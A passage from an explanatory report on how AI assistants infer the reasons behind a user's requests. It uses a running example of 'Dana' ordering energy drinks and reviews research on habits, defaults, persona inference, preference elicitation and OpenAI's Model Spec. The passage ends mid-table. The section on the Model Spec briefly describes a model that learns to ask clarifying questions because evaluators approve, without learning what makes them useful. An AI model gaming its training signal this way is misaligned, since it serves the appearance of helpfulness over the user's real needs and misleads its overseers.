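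*Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder* (Loughman and Haslam, 2018) covers only explanations involving the brain or nervous system, such as "chemical imbalance". The table gives its results from seven experiments that compared these with psychological or social explanations. An effect of 1 would mean the two groups' average ratings differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary.

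| Effect of a brain-based explanation on | Number of experiments | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 4 | −0.24 | −0.73 to 0.26 |
| Wish to keep a distance | 3 | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Perceived danger | 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Pessimism about recovery | 5 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 |

The rise in pessimism is fairly consistent across the two reviews. A fall in blame is less certain. Loughman and Haslam found no reliable decrease, and although four experiments are too few to rule one out, surveys also showed no link between believing in brain-based causes and blaming people less. Every experiment used a psychological or social explanation for comparison, so some of the pessimism may reflect the greater hope people get from those explanations.

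Loughman and Haslam suspect that people take "brain disease" to mean a fixed inner defect, although neuroscientists know that brains change. They also suggest that people may think someone with a brain disorder isn't in control. Dana's tiredness is not a mental disorder, so effects of this size may not apply to her. But an assistant that writes "caffeine-dependent" in her profile could lead itself, or Dana if she reads it, to make the same mistake. "Slept badly this week" records a biological cause without implying that it is permanent, and the assistant can delete it next week.

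### Habits

Robinson and Berridge retell a story in which the psychologist Edwin Guthrie told a visitor that eating an apple was an excellent way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had just finished an apple, and finishing food was his usual cue to light a cigarette.

On this traditional view, cues set off habits mainly when attention is elsewhere. Many modern researchers instead identify a habit by testing whether a behaviour continues after its result has lost its value. For example, in *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave people at a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh. They ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room, and also in the cinema when they had to use their non-dominant hand.

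Robinson and Berridge object that a behaviour can survive the loss of its goal for reasons other than habit, including a strong "wanting". This is a fair criticism of the test, but the popcorn study partly addresses it. If the cinema had only made people crave popcorn, having them eat with the other hand should have made little difference. Habit alone also explains addiction poorly, because addicted people are often very resourceful in finding money and a seller.

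This helps the assistant distinguish explanations that all fit Dana's monthly tap. A habit depends on the usual cue and movement, so if the shop redesigned its reminder or asked her to type a quantity, she might stop to think and decide against the order. If the reminder triggers a craving, she would probably put up with the extra typing. If she has a settled plan to keep a crate in the office, she would order one even if the reminder never came.

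### Defaults

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Dana's shop might renew her order automatically and send a crate unless she cancels.

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea measured the strength of a default in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), a study of a large American company's retirement savings plan. New employees originally had to sign up for the plan. The company then began enrolling them automatically, at 3% of their pay, unless they opted out. Of the employees hired in the year after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, although the earlier group had had longer to join. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the 3% rate and the default investment fund, a combination that very few earlier employees had chosen.

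If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 37 of every 86 participants, or 43%, were in the plan because of the default. An observer who read their participation as a preference for saving would be wrong, or at least would have no good evidence for it. The same caution applies to the earlier employees who hadn't joined, since many might have been happy to save if someone had signed them up.

Some people keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they put the decision off. Others take it as advice, so they have a reason for keeping it and the explanation isn't purely mechanical. If Dana accepts the standard crate size because she assumes the shop knows what most offices need, telling her that it doesn't should change her mind. If she never noticed that there were other sizes, the assistant needs to show her the options.

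### The man who turned on radios

Suppose Dana places her monthly order only out of habit. One month the reminder doesn't appear, and the assistant, which has learned the pattern, could place the order for her. Does her habit give the assistant any reason to do so?

The philosopher Warren Quinn raised a similar question in 1993 by imagining a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that he acts intentionally, since he would avoid a room if he believed its radios were wired to explosives. Quinn held that this disposition may help explain why the man turns on a radio but gives him no reason to do it.

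Smithies and Weiss defend this verdict by imagining what the man would think if he reflected on his behaviour. He doesn't feel like listening, he doesn't enjoy turning radios on, and nobody benefits. The fact that he keeps doing it doesn't justify it. They hold that people have a reason to act, in the sense relevant to whether acting is rational, only if it would be rational for them to conclude on reflection that they have one, and the radio man could not rationally conclude this.

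Philosophers disagree about what Quinn's radio man lacks. Quinn says it is the thought that turning on radios leads to something good, which recalls Anscombe's demand for a desirability characterisation. Smithies and Weiss reply that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it can't form beliefs about what is good. Michael Smith says the man wouldn't like the result, but people can feel drawn to things they won't enjoy, such as a retirement that will bore them. Smithies and Weiss conclude that he lacks any feeling of attraction, or any tendency to have one. Feeling attracted to something presents it in a positive light, and they think this gives a person some reason to pursue it, though other reasons may be stronger. On their view, even someone who feels like drinking a can of paint has a reason to drink it, but the prospect of being sick easily outweighs that reason.

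The cocaine users who kept pressing a button they considered worthless come close to being real radio men. If they felt no attraction to the button, Smithies and Weiss's account implies that their tendency to press it gave them no reason to press it. By contrast, someone with a conscious craving does feel drawn to something, even though the craving may be unpleasant.

Smithies and Weiss are discussing the man's own reasons, but their argument also affects anyone who might help him. If he has no reason to turn on radios, a friend who points out the ones he missed isn't doing him a favour. One objection is that he might be upset if he couldn't reach them, but then his distress gives the friend the reason to help. A stronger objection is that he might ask for help. People are generally entitled to run their own lives without justifying every request, so his asking would give the friend some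 reason to comply, even though the disposition alone would not.

When Dana taps yes on the reminder, she is making a request, even if she does it out of habit. If no reminder appears, her assistant can only predict that she would have tapped yes, so it should ask whether she wants a crate. If she says she feels like having some, the radio man is no longer a good comparison.

### When the cause should change the response

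Biological explanations matter to the assistant when they change what would help. If Dana mentions that she has a headache and has had no caffeine since yesterday, she is probably in withdrawal. A coffee from the office kitchen would help her more than a crate that arrives on Thursday. But adenosine helps explain nearly every evening coffee, so it gives the assistant no reason to treat one order differently from another.

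Illness can matter much more. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling or shopping. If a user has mentioned starting such a drug and then begins buying far more than usual, the assistant should bring up this side effect and suggest talking to the doctor who prescribed it. In most cases, though, an illness explains a request without changing the right response, as when someone with a cold orders soup.

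Mechanical explanations matter most when circumstances have changed but a habit or default hasn't. Dana may have set up a monthly crate order when her team had eight members. If it now has three, the assistant should ask whether she wants a smaller order. But many habits still serve their original purpose. If she reorders coffee filters every month without thinking and uses them all, habit explains the order, but the assistant can ignore that explanation.

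## How language models infer users' reasons, and how well

Inverse planning starts from a list of possible beliefs and desires written by a researcher, but a language model can write its own list. Given Dana's message and a few of her earlier choices, it will readily produce an explanation such as "Dana has a deadline and wants caffeine tonight." Researchers have mostly tested whether such explanations fit choices people have already made. The explanations are much worse at predicting what the same people choose next.

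### Inferring a persona from a choice

Preference data record which of two answers people chose but not why. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer the reasons. In the paper's example, someone asks about taking brownies to a cake sale. Most people prefer a short, direct answer, but a practical person might prefer the rejected answer because it also explains how to package the brownies.

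Their method has two steps:

1. Persona inference takes a prompt and two answers. It returns a one-sentence persona, a description of someone who would prefer the first answer to the second.
2. Persona tailoring takes a prompt and a persona, and returns an answer suited to that person.

Swapping the two answers in the first step produces a persona for the answer that people rejected.

Balepur and colleagues tested nine models on advice questions, Reddit posts, conversations with an assistant, and memory aids for learning vocabulary. To score a persona, they showed it to GPT-4o with both answers and asked which one the person described would prefer. The persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o picked the intended answer. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, reached 91% accuracy. Three doctoral students who made the same judgements agreed with GPT-4o 90% of the time.

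Some people could plausibly prefer the rejected answers too. Llama's personas for these answers were only about 6 percentage points less accurate than its personas for chosen answers. The students rated 80 personas and found both kinds believable, though they expected fewer people to fit the ones for rejected answers. In one dataset of advice questions, the personas for chosen answers tended to describe "meticulous" people and those for rejected answers "direct" people, so a model trained only on the majority's choices would learn to write long answers for everyone.

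### What the 91% measures

The accuracy figure shows only that a reason would fit a choice, not that it produced the choice. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they have no correct answers to compare with, because many personas can explain the same preference. Someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" may be vegetarian, enjoy enthusiasm or like short answers.

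Suppose Dana asks how to stay awake and picks a one-line answer over a detailed one. A judge would expect that choice if told that the user is busy, is too tired to read much, or is reading on a small screen, so all three reasons would count as accurate even if only one were true. People who confabulate also give reasons that fit their choices, so a high score on this test doesn't rule out a good deal of confabulation.

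The personas for rejected answers explain even less of anyone's behaviour. The annotator picked the other answer, so these personas describe only someone who might have preferred the rejected one. That isn't a problem if the aim is to prepare a model for a wide range of users. But an assistant trying to infer why Dana chose something needs more than a description of someone who might choose the same thing.

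Balepur and colleagues also warn that even if a persona correctly describes people who would prefer the rejected answer to the chosen one, that answer may not be the best one for them. Adding the rejected answers and their personas to the training data brought little benefit, so they used only chosen answers for the second step. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to produce answers suited to personas written by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. For comparison, they trained the same 8B model on the same preferences without personas. Both versions received a persona when answering test questions.

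A language model rated the tailored version's answer as better suited to the persona in 45.8% of comparisons and the other version's in 26.7%, with ties in the rest. Its ratings matched those of two of the researchers only 62% of the time, so the test with people matters more. In that test, eight students wrote 144 personas for twelve questions and rated both versions' answers. On the advice questions, the tailored answers fitted the personas significantly better and addressed the question just as well. On questions from assistant conversations, they fitted the personas only a little better and addressed the question slightly less well.

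That test is small, and the students told the models what the person needed. The result therefore shows that training on inferred personas helps a model use a description it is given, but not that the model could have inferred the description itself. The tailored model also tended to accept whatever persona it received, even when this led to inaccurate or irrelevant answers. If an assistant wrongly records that Dana is a competitive gamer, a model trained this way may tailor its answers to that error.

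### Predicting the next choice

A harder test is to infer a persona from someone's past choices and use it to predict a new one. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on several methods, including persona inference. They argue that earlier systems mix up a person's stable traits with the circumstances of a particular conversation (an "episode"). Dana's assistant has the same problem when it tries to tell whether her request reflects a lasting taste or just tonight's deadline.

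Their own system does most of its work without readable reasons:

1. A language model reads a past choice with a prompt that asks what kind of person would make it. The system keeps the model's output as a vector, a list of numbers, and never turns it into a sentence.
2. The system matches these vectors to the nearest entries in a shared "codebook", which it has learned from many people's choices. The entries for one person make up that person's persona.
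3. A second model combines the persona with the current conversation. One version writes a description of what the person probably wants in this episode, including their intent and preferred style, and a separate language model uses it to predict their choice. The other version gives each answer a reward for the Bradley-Terry formula.

The matching step lets the system detect that someone making a decision at work and someone shopping online may both prefer brief, direct answers. The first version outputs readable text, but it represents the persona behind that text as a set of numbers.

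Zhang and colleagues used two datasets. Prism contains the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, many about values and controversial subjects, and Arena contains comparisons by users of a public website. The people in the test had not appeared in training, and the choices to predict came from different conversations than those in each person's history. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-120B, acting as judge, predicted a person's choice correctly with each kind of help. Guessing would score 50%.

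| What the judge received | Prism | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 56.3% | 64.4% |
| A persona inferred by GPT-OSS-120B with Balepur and colleagues' method | 54.0% | 61.7% |
| A persona inferred by Llama 3.1 8B with the same method | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| Five similar past choices | 56.5% | 62.4% |
| EpiPersona's description | 59.4% | 66.1% |

Personas from Balepur and colleagues' method raised accuracy on Prism by at most 1.3 points with a different judge, and they lowered accuracy on Arena with both judges. Other ways of writing personas as text gained up to 2.5 points on Prism, but the best of them gained only about half a point on Arena. EpiPersona did best, but it beat a judge that knew nothing about the person by only about 3 points on Prism. On Arena it led by less than 2 points, well within the margin of error of about 4.

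The two tests use different data and models as well as measuring different things, so the drop from 91% to below 60% doesn't measure the gap between fitting and predicting. No method could reach 100%, because people don't always choose consistently. But the comparison with a judge given nothing is fair, since it uses the same choices. It suggests that a believable account of why someone preferred one answer often helps little in predicting their next preference.

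Separating persona from episode seems to help most when circumstances change. When the new conversation resembled few of the old ones, EpiPersona's accuracy fell by about 4 points, compared with 18 and 14 for two methods that write personas as text. If this result holds up, such a system might work better than a written profile when Dana moves from late-night deadlines to planning a holiday.

However, she can't inspect it, because nobody can tell from a codebook entry whether it stands for a taste, a habit or a run of bad nights. Zhang and colleagues also warn that such vectors may encode a person's health or political beliefs even if the person never disclosed them.

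### Inferences a user can edit

Another approach keeps the numbers but translates them into words that the user can correct. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that two options usually differ in many ways. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably cares about small classes rather than alphabetical order, but a standard preference model does not inherently favour the first explanation.

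Their method takes a collection of choices in some field, such as films, and finds a few dimensions on which people's preferences are likely to differ. A language model first writes reasons for picking each option in a large sample of pairs. It then condenses these reasons into ten or fifteen dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour, and compares options on each one. Finally, the method finds the direction in a text-encoding model's internal representation that best matches each dimension. A person's preferences become one weight per dimension:

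P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[sum of weight × (A's score − B's score) over all dimensions]))

After each choice, the system can show the person the inferences it would draw, in words such as "love" or "aren't into". The person can confirm each inference, remove it, or change its level. The system averages these responses to get a starting estimate for each weight. Suppose it has shown Dana the inference that she likes sweet drinks four times, each time with a strength of 0.8, and she has confirmed it three times and removed it once. The average is (3 × 0.8 + 0) / 4, or 0.6. The system rescales this figure, then searches for weights that are close to it and also explain her choices.

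Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the other 19.

| Change to the model | Compared with | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the ten named dimensions | Ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Let people confirm or remove inferences | Named dimensions alone | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
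| Let people change the level of inferences | Named dimensions alone | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The first row is good evidence that language models can identify which considerations usually matter in a choice. The same models have difficulty explaining one person's preferences, but they can provide a sensible shortlist of candidates, and a system can then use the person's own choices to select among them. Corrections helped in three of the four remaining comparisons, and the fourth result is too small to distinguish from no effect. Corrections helped most early on, when the system had seen few choices.

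People also preferred summaries of their tastes that took their corrections into account. This was true even of those who had confirmed or removed inferences about films, although their corrections had not improved the model's predictions about them. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers retuned the model before measuring its accuracy, while participants had judged summaries from the original settings. But it is a reason to be cautious about relying on people's approval. If the assistant tells Dana that she likes bold flavours and she agrees, her agreement shows that she accepts the description, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of her next order.

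### A lean towards reasons and character

Language models may also favour some kinds of explanation over others. The clearest evidence concerns how rational they assume people to be. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to predict people's choices between gambles. The models' predictions fit expected value theory better than people's actual choices did. The theory holds that people pick whatever pays most on average. For example, an 80% chance of £40 is worth £32 on average, so the theory predicts that people will take it over a guaranteed £30, but many people take the £30.

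An assistant with this bias will infer too much from a single order. Suppose it thinks energy drinks are equally likely to be worth 1 more to Dana than coffee or 1 less, and she then orders energy drinks. If β in the Boltzmann rule is 1, the probability that she prefers them rises to 73%. An assistant that assumes she chooses more carefully, with β at 3, will put it at 95%. It will also be slow to consider that she may have tapped yes out of habit.

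Liu and colleagues found that people share this assumption when they interpret each other. The models' inferences about someone's preferences from that person's choices correlated strongly with people's inferences. Comparing a model with human judges may therefore not reveal the bias. The students who agreed with GPT-4o about Balepur and colleagues' personas could have made the same mistake as the model.

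An experiment's design can also determine the level of explanation before a model produces anything. Balepur and colleagues' personas all take the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation of preference]", which invites descriptions of character such as "a logical thinker". The reasons in *From Weights to Words* are reasons to choose an option, so the list of dimensions is unlikely to include the fact that the option appeared first. Both formats largely exclude explanations such as an empty shop, a headache or a monthly reminder, so we can't tell from these studies how often a model would give them if it were free to.

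EpiPersona at least separates the person from the episode, but Zhang and colleagues don't test whether it correctly attributes a particular choice to one or the other. None of these experiments directly tests character against situation. Researchers could do so by copying the Castro essay study. They would tell a model that the shop sold only energy drinks and see how far it lowered its estimate of Dana's liking for them.

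Most of the evidence about rationality and personas comes from models that are no longer current. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Newer models may account better for people's habits and mistakes, but this needs testing. The stereotyping experiments found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 tend to rely on a person's group, so newer models' errors could also come from the social level.

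### Asking compared with guessing

An assistant that can't infer a reason reliably could ask for it. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, a language model interviewed people about what they wanted, for instance with open-ended questions. The answers were often more informative than instructions or labelled examples that people had written by themselves, and people reported that answering took less effort. The questions also raised considerations they had not thought of.

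Models are less successful when they have to decide what to ask and when to stop. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on ten sets of questions in mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning, pairing the questions with 100 invented users who each had preferences about how a model should explain the answer. One user might want reassurance and plain language, while another wants technical terms. Only some preferences mattered for each question, and a model had up to five turns to discover them. Another language model played the user, answering truthfully but volunteering nothing.

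The researchers graded each answer on every relevant preference and weighted the grades by importance. If brevity has a weight of 0.7 and plain language 0.3, an answer that scores 4 for brevity and 2 for plain language gets 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2, or 3.4. Every model answered under three conditions. In the baseline condition it knew nothing about the user, in the discovery condition it could ask, and in the oracle condition it received all the relevant preferences at the start. The final score shows how much of the possible improvement a model achieved by asking:

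score = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

If the baseline answer is graded 3.0, the discovery answer 2.8 and the oracle answer 4.0, the score is −20, so the user would have been better off with the generic baseline answer.

This happened in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set, or 29%. The best score on any set was 40.3, so no model achieved half of the improvement that knowing the preferences would have allowed. Claude Opus 4 improved on its baseline in all ten sets, whereas OpenAI's o3 scored −50.4 on one set of logic questions.

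Models could ask up to five questions but averaged fewer than 1.5, and those that asked more tended to do better. Li and colleagues conclude that models ask too little. That may be part of the explanation, but the correlation doesn't show that more questions would have helped. When the researchers made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved results in social reasoning but worsened them in mathematics and science. The quality of the questions and how a model uses the answers must matter too.

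Adapting to the user also led to more wrong answers. Average accuracy was 65.2% at baseline, 61.8% when models received the preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask for them. Most of this drop occurred even when models didn't have to ask, so it seems to come from trying to satisfy the preferences while solving the problem.

These results probably don't transfer directly to Dana. The simulated users never got impatient and knew their own preferences, which is often not true of real people. The preferences were also about how to explain something, and asking whether Dana wants a short answer wouldn't reveal why she wants the drinks. But a person's reason for asking can affect which style they prefer. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice may want medical terms when she is studying for an exam and plain language when she is facing an emergency herself. Given her reason for asking, a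 model could choose the right style without a separate question. If it had instead stored "likes medical terms" after the exam, it would use the wrong style in the emergency.

*PrefDisco* compares asking with not personalising at all, so it doesn't test asking against guessing. The experiments on films and moral dilemmas come closer, because they compare a guess hidden from the user with one the user can correct. Correcting a guess usually helped, and it takes less effort than answering an open question. At 11 p.m., Dana could answer "I'm assuming you need these tonight" more easily than "What are your goals for this purchase?"

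### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI gives its intended answer to some of these questions in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and released the latest version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. They can then use good judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to what people intend and subject to their oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what someone intends and prefers.

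OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, gives more specific guidance on assumptions and questions. It uses the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant should work out which actions depend heavily on its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It should also consider the implied intent of an instruction as well as its wording. Indirect evidence, such as context or the user's history, can override some defaults, so someone who asks for a realistic pirate voice has implicitly accepted some swearing.

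In September 2025, OpenAI added a related principle that compares an assistant acting for someone to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The user must have agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the assistant's actions, subgoals and costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice, so the older text probably still reflects the company's approach fairly well.

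Under these principles, Dana's assistant could reasonably choose a delivery slot if she hadn't mentioned one and all the slots were free. It should check with her before paying extra for speed or replacing the crate with coffee, because those would change the cost or the goal she agreed to.

The Spec's guidance is mostly about intentions, values and preferences, which belong to the psychological level. Context serves mainly as evidence of what the user has in mind. This works well for a deadline, but it is less clear what faithfulness to Dana's intent requires when she taps yes on a reminder, intending nothing in particular beyond the tap. Human agency, one of the Spec's five values, may help here. OpenAI describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Telling Dana that half of last month's crate is left would serve that value without overruling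 her.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. It also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the service that doesn't benefit them. But OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model might learn that evaluators approve of clarifying questions without learning what makes one useful. It could then ask Dana which flavour she wants and never mention that the crate will arrive on Thursday.

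## Rules for choosing the level

Even if an assistant correctly inferred every explanation of Dana's request, it would still have to decide which one to act on and which to remember. Its evidence may not settle that choice, because several explanations can be true at once. Robertson and Wilson's *Introduction* (2024), which opens a book on levels of explanation, gives the example of a bushfire that lightning and climate change can both explain.

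The assistant needs a rule for choosing between compatible explanations. It could pick the one that best predicts what Dana will do, the one with the right amount of detail, the one that affects what the assistant does next, or the one that Dana herself would accept.

### Prediction

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use prediction to choose between a purpose and a mechanism. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to each input, and an agent if we describe it by a goal it pursues. Since we can describe any system either way, they calculate which description makes its behaviour more probable. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

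P(agent given behaviour) = P(behaviour given agent) / [P(behaviour given agent) + P(behaviour given device)]

Each likelihood on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices, because the observer doesn't know in advance which goal or which set of reactions to expect.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They calculated whether the triangle was more likely to be an agent, which had one of the balloons as its goal and usually took a best step towards it, or a device, which chose each move by what was in front of it and which way it had last moved. A device was more probable when the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability of an agent was 99.9%. An agent was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to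 reach a balloon 36 steps away, because reaching that balloon at all was so hard.

The same calculation applies to Dana's reminders. Suppose she has had six, three when she had plenty of cans left and three when she had almost none. If we model her as a device, she taps yes 90% of the time regardless of how many cans she has. If we model her as an agent who wants to keep drinks in stock, she taps yes 90% of the time when she is running low and 10% of the time otherwise. If she tapped yes all six times, the likelihood is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, under the device model and 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.0007, under the agent model. The probability that she was trying to keep drinks in stock is then about 0.1%. If she tapped yes only when she was running low, the probability is 99.9%.

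The result depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The calculation favoured an agent if the observer allowed for changes of goal, and a device if not. Similarly, if Dana orders drinks for a report one week and for her team the next, an assistant that expects a single fixed purpose may attribute both orders to habit. If the list of goals had included running in circles, the circling triangle could have been classed as an agent, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any behaviour fits some goal.

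The opposite problem arises if the list of devices is unlimited. A device could then simulate an entire agent, so describing something as a device would take at most a fixed amount of code more than describing it as an agent, however purposeful it looked. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by penalising long-running programs. They accept that the resulting probability depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

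Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn human values, applies a similar test to individual preferences. Steiner calls a preference competent if treating someone as an agent who has it helps to predict what they do in a wide range of situations. A preference for two bananas over one is competent if it keeps giving the right predictions. It is less competent if the person's answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which they hear the arguments. One way to measure this is to score the whole model of the person that contains the preference:

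competence = bits of predictive usefulness − bits of model complexity

A model gains one bit of usefulness each time it doubles the probability of what the person actually did, and it loses one for each binary digit needed to write it down. Suppose "prefers energy drinks to coffee" takes 10 bits to write down. If Dana picks energy drinks three times in four, this model gains an average of 0.19 bits per choice over random guessing, so it makes up for its length after about 53 choices. If "taps yes when the reminder appears" also takes 10 bits and is right 95% of the time, it gains an average of 0.71 bits per reminder and makes up for its length after about 14 reminders.

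This more successful predictor doesn't refer to desires. An observer with unlimited data and computing power could go further and predict the movements of Dana's thumb from the physics of her body, also without referring to desires. Steiner argues in *The AI is the model* that we can think of people as having desires only if we describe them at a suitable level of abstraction, and that there is no one true level. The things people want also need abstract descriptions. To recognise that Steiner wants to go to the gym, an AI needs a concept of the gym as well as of Steiner, because Steiner doesn't want a particular arrangement of atoms.

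Steiner therefore scores only models that are already structured as agents, and admits that it is unclear how to define that set. Because of this restriction, the score can help an assistant decide what Dana wants only after someone has chosen to explain her behavior by her wants.

Prediction is also a poor guide to importance. Steiner points out that someone can care deeply about a value they are still unsure of and be far more consistent about something trivial. If Dana says she wants to cut down on caffeine but rarely does anything about it, that wish will predict her choices poorly, while her favourite brand will predict them well. Steiner replies that a preference that is basically useless for predicting someone can't be very important to them. This reply is less convincing when something is keeping the person from acting on the preference. Dana's wish might predict very little until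 the reminders stop, and a good deal afterwards.

### Proportionality

An explanation can predict well and still contain the wrong amount of detail. Proportionality requires a cited cause to include all the detail that makes a difference to the effect, and no more. The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced it in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon that pecks at red targets of any shade and at no others. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since she would have pecked at a crimson one too.

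Yablo makes the idea precise in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*. X screens off Y from an effect if the effect would still have happened had X occurred without Y. Being red screens off being scarlet, because a red target of another shade would still have made Sophie peck. A proportional cause screens off every more detailed version of itself and is not screened off by any less detailed version. Being coloured doesn't screen off being red, because Sophie ignores green targets.

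Yablo uses this to defend explanations that cite the mind. When someone winces in pain, a brain state underlies the pain, but they would have winced even if a slightly different brain state had underlain it. In an example Yablo takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto it. Countless brain states would qualify as this desire, and even someone who knew all about cats could not describe them all in anatomical terms.

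The rule can improve an assistant's notes about Dana. "She had a report due at 9.15" is too detailed if she would have placed the same order for a report due at 10. "She had something to do the next day" is too vague if she wouldn't have ordered energy drinks before a dentist's appointment. "She had to work late" may be about right.

But the assistant can't use proportionality to choose between citing the deadline and citing the reminder. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) distinguishes vertical from horizontal differences between explanations. Two explanations of a car crash differ vertically if one cites a speed of 50 mph and the other a speed of over 30 mph, because they describe the same feature with different precision. They differ horizontally if one cites a wet road and the other an angry driver, because either could have been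 present without the other. Dana's deadline and the reminder also differ horizontally. Proportionality concerns vertical differences, such as whether to cite her wish for caffeine or the brain state that underlies it.

Franklin-Hall argues that the philosopher James Woodward's version of the rule doesn't settle even these. On Franklin-Hall's reading, it requires each alternative cause to go with a different alternative effect. The contrast between red and not red passes this test, because Sophie pecks in one case and not in the other. But the contrast between scarlet and cyan also passes, so the test gives no reason to prefer the more general explanation.

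One repair is to require the alternatives to cover every possibility, which scarlet and cyan don't. Franklin-Hall replies that this makes the explanation too abstract. Suppose Sophie also pecks if someone feeds her, tickles her chin or stimulates part of her brain. The explanation that covers the most possibilities is then that she saw red or got food or a tickle or a jolt, which barely explains why she pecked this time. An ecologist who followed the rule would explain a shortage of rabbits by "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake", even if only the number of foxes had changed. For Dana, the equivalent is "she was in one of the states in which she orders energy drinks", which is true every time she orders and so doesn't help explain any particular order.

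Another fix is to prefer causes that keep working when background conditions change. This counts against the long list, because each item on it needs its own conditions, such as enough light for Sophie to see red. However, we could add all those conditions to the list, and the longer list would do perfectly on every test.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, concedes that the earlier version fails and replaces it. Under the new version, when we can actually produce several explanations of the same effect, we should prefer those that more fully represent what the effect depends on. An explanation can fall short by including a dependence that doesn't exist (falsity) or leaving out one that does (omission). "Scarlet rather than cyan" is true but leaves out that crimson would have the same effect, so "red rather than not red" is better.

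The long list also leaves something out. A blindfold would stop Sophie from responding to red targets but not to tickling, and we can represent this only if we treat each cause as a separate variable. For the same reason, an assistant should keep separate entries for Dana's deadlines, her team, her sleep and the reminder, instead of combining them into a single reward for energy drinks.

Proportionality is a matter of degree, because explanations can omit more or less. In *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward treats it as one consideration in favour of a causal claim, not a condition for its truth. Woodward knows of only one series of experiments on whether people judge causes this way, by Lien and Cheng (2000), which found that proportionality strongly influenced people's judgments.

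This answers the objection about lumping, but it doesn't show that the more general explanation is better. A complete table of which colours make Sophie peck represents the dependence just as fully as "red" does. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, observes that Woodward has given up trying to show that generality is better and claims only that we may leave out details that are conditionally irrelevant. Once we know that the target is red, for example, the shade makes no further difference to whether Sophie pecks. Woodward also leaves open when to stop adding separate causes, and a full account of Dana's orders might need hundreds.

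Sometimes the more specific explanation even seems better. The survey gives the example of Socrates, who died because he drank hemlock. "Because he drank some poison" sounds worse, although many other poisons would have killed him. A historian has good reason to prefer "hemlock", but an assistant that has to find a substitute needs to know what else would have had the same effect.

### Usefulness for the decision

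Woodward stresses that a detail is relevant or irrelevant only to a particular effect, which the person seeking the explanation has to specify. An assistant mainly needs to know which of its available acts would be best for Dana. If it takes that as the effect, it should distinguish two explanations only when they call for different acts. Kinney and Lombrozo, who discuss how finely to describe causes in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, agree with Woodward that a theory of causal reasoning should be judged by how well it helps people achieve their goals.

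Suppose the assistant can either have a small pack of energy drinks delivered tonight or order the crate. If Dana has a deadline, or slept badly and can't stay awake, she needs caffeine soon and the pack is better, so the assistant needn't find out which is true. But if she is ordering out of habit, the crate is better. The table shows what each act would be worth to her.

| Act | If she has a deadline | If it is a habit |
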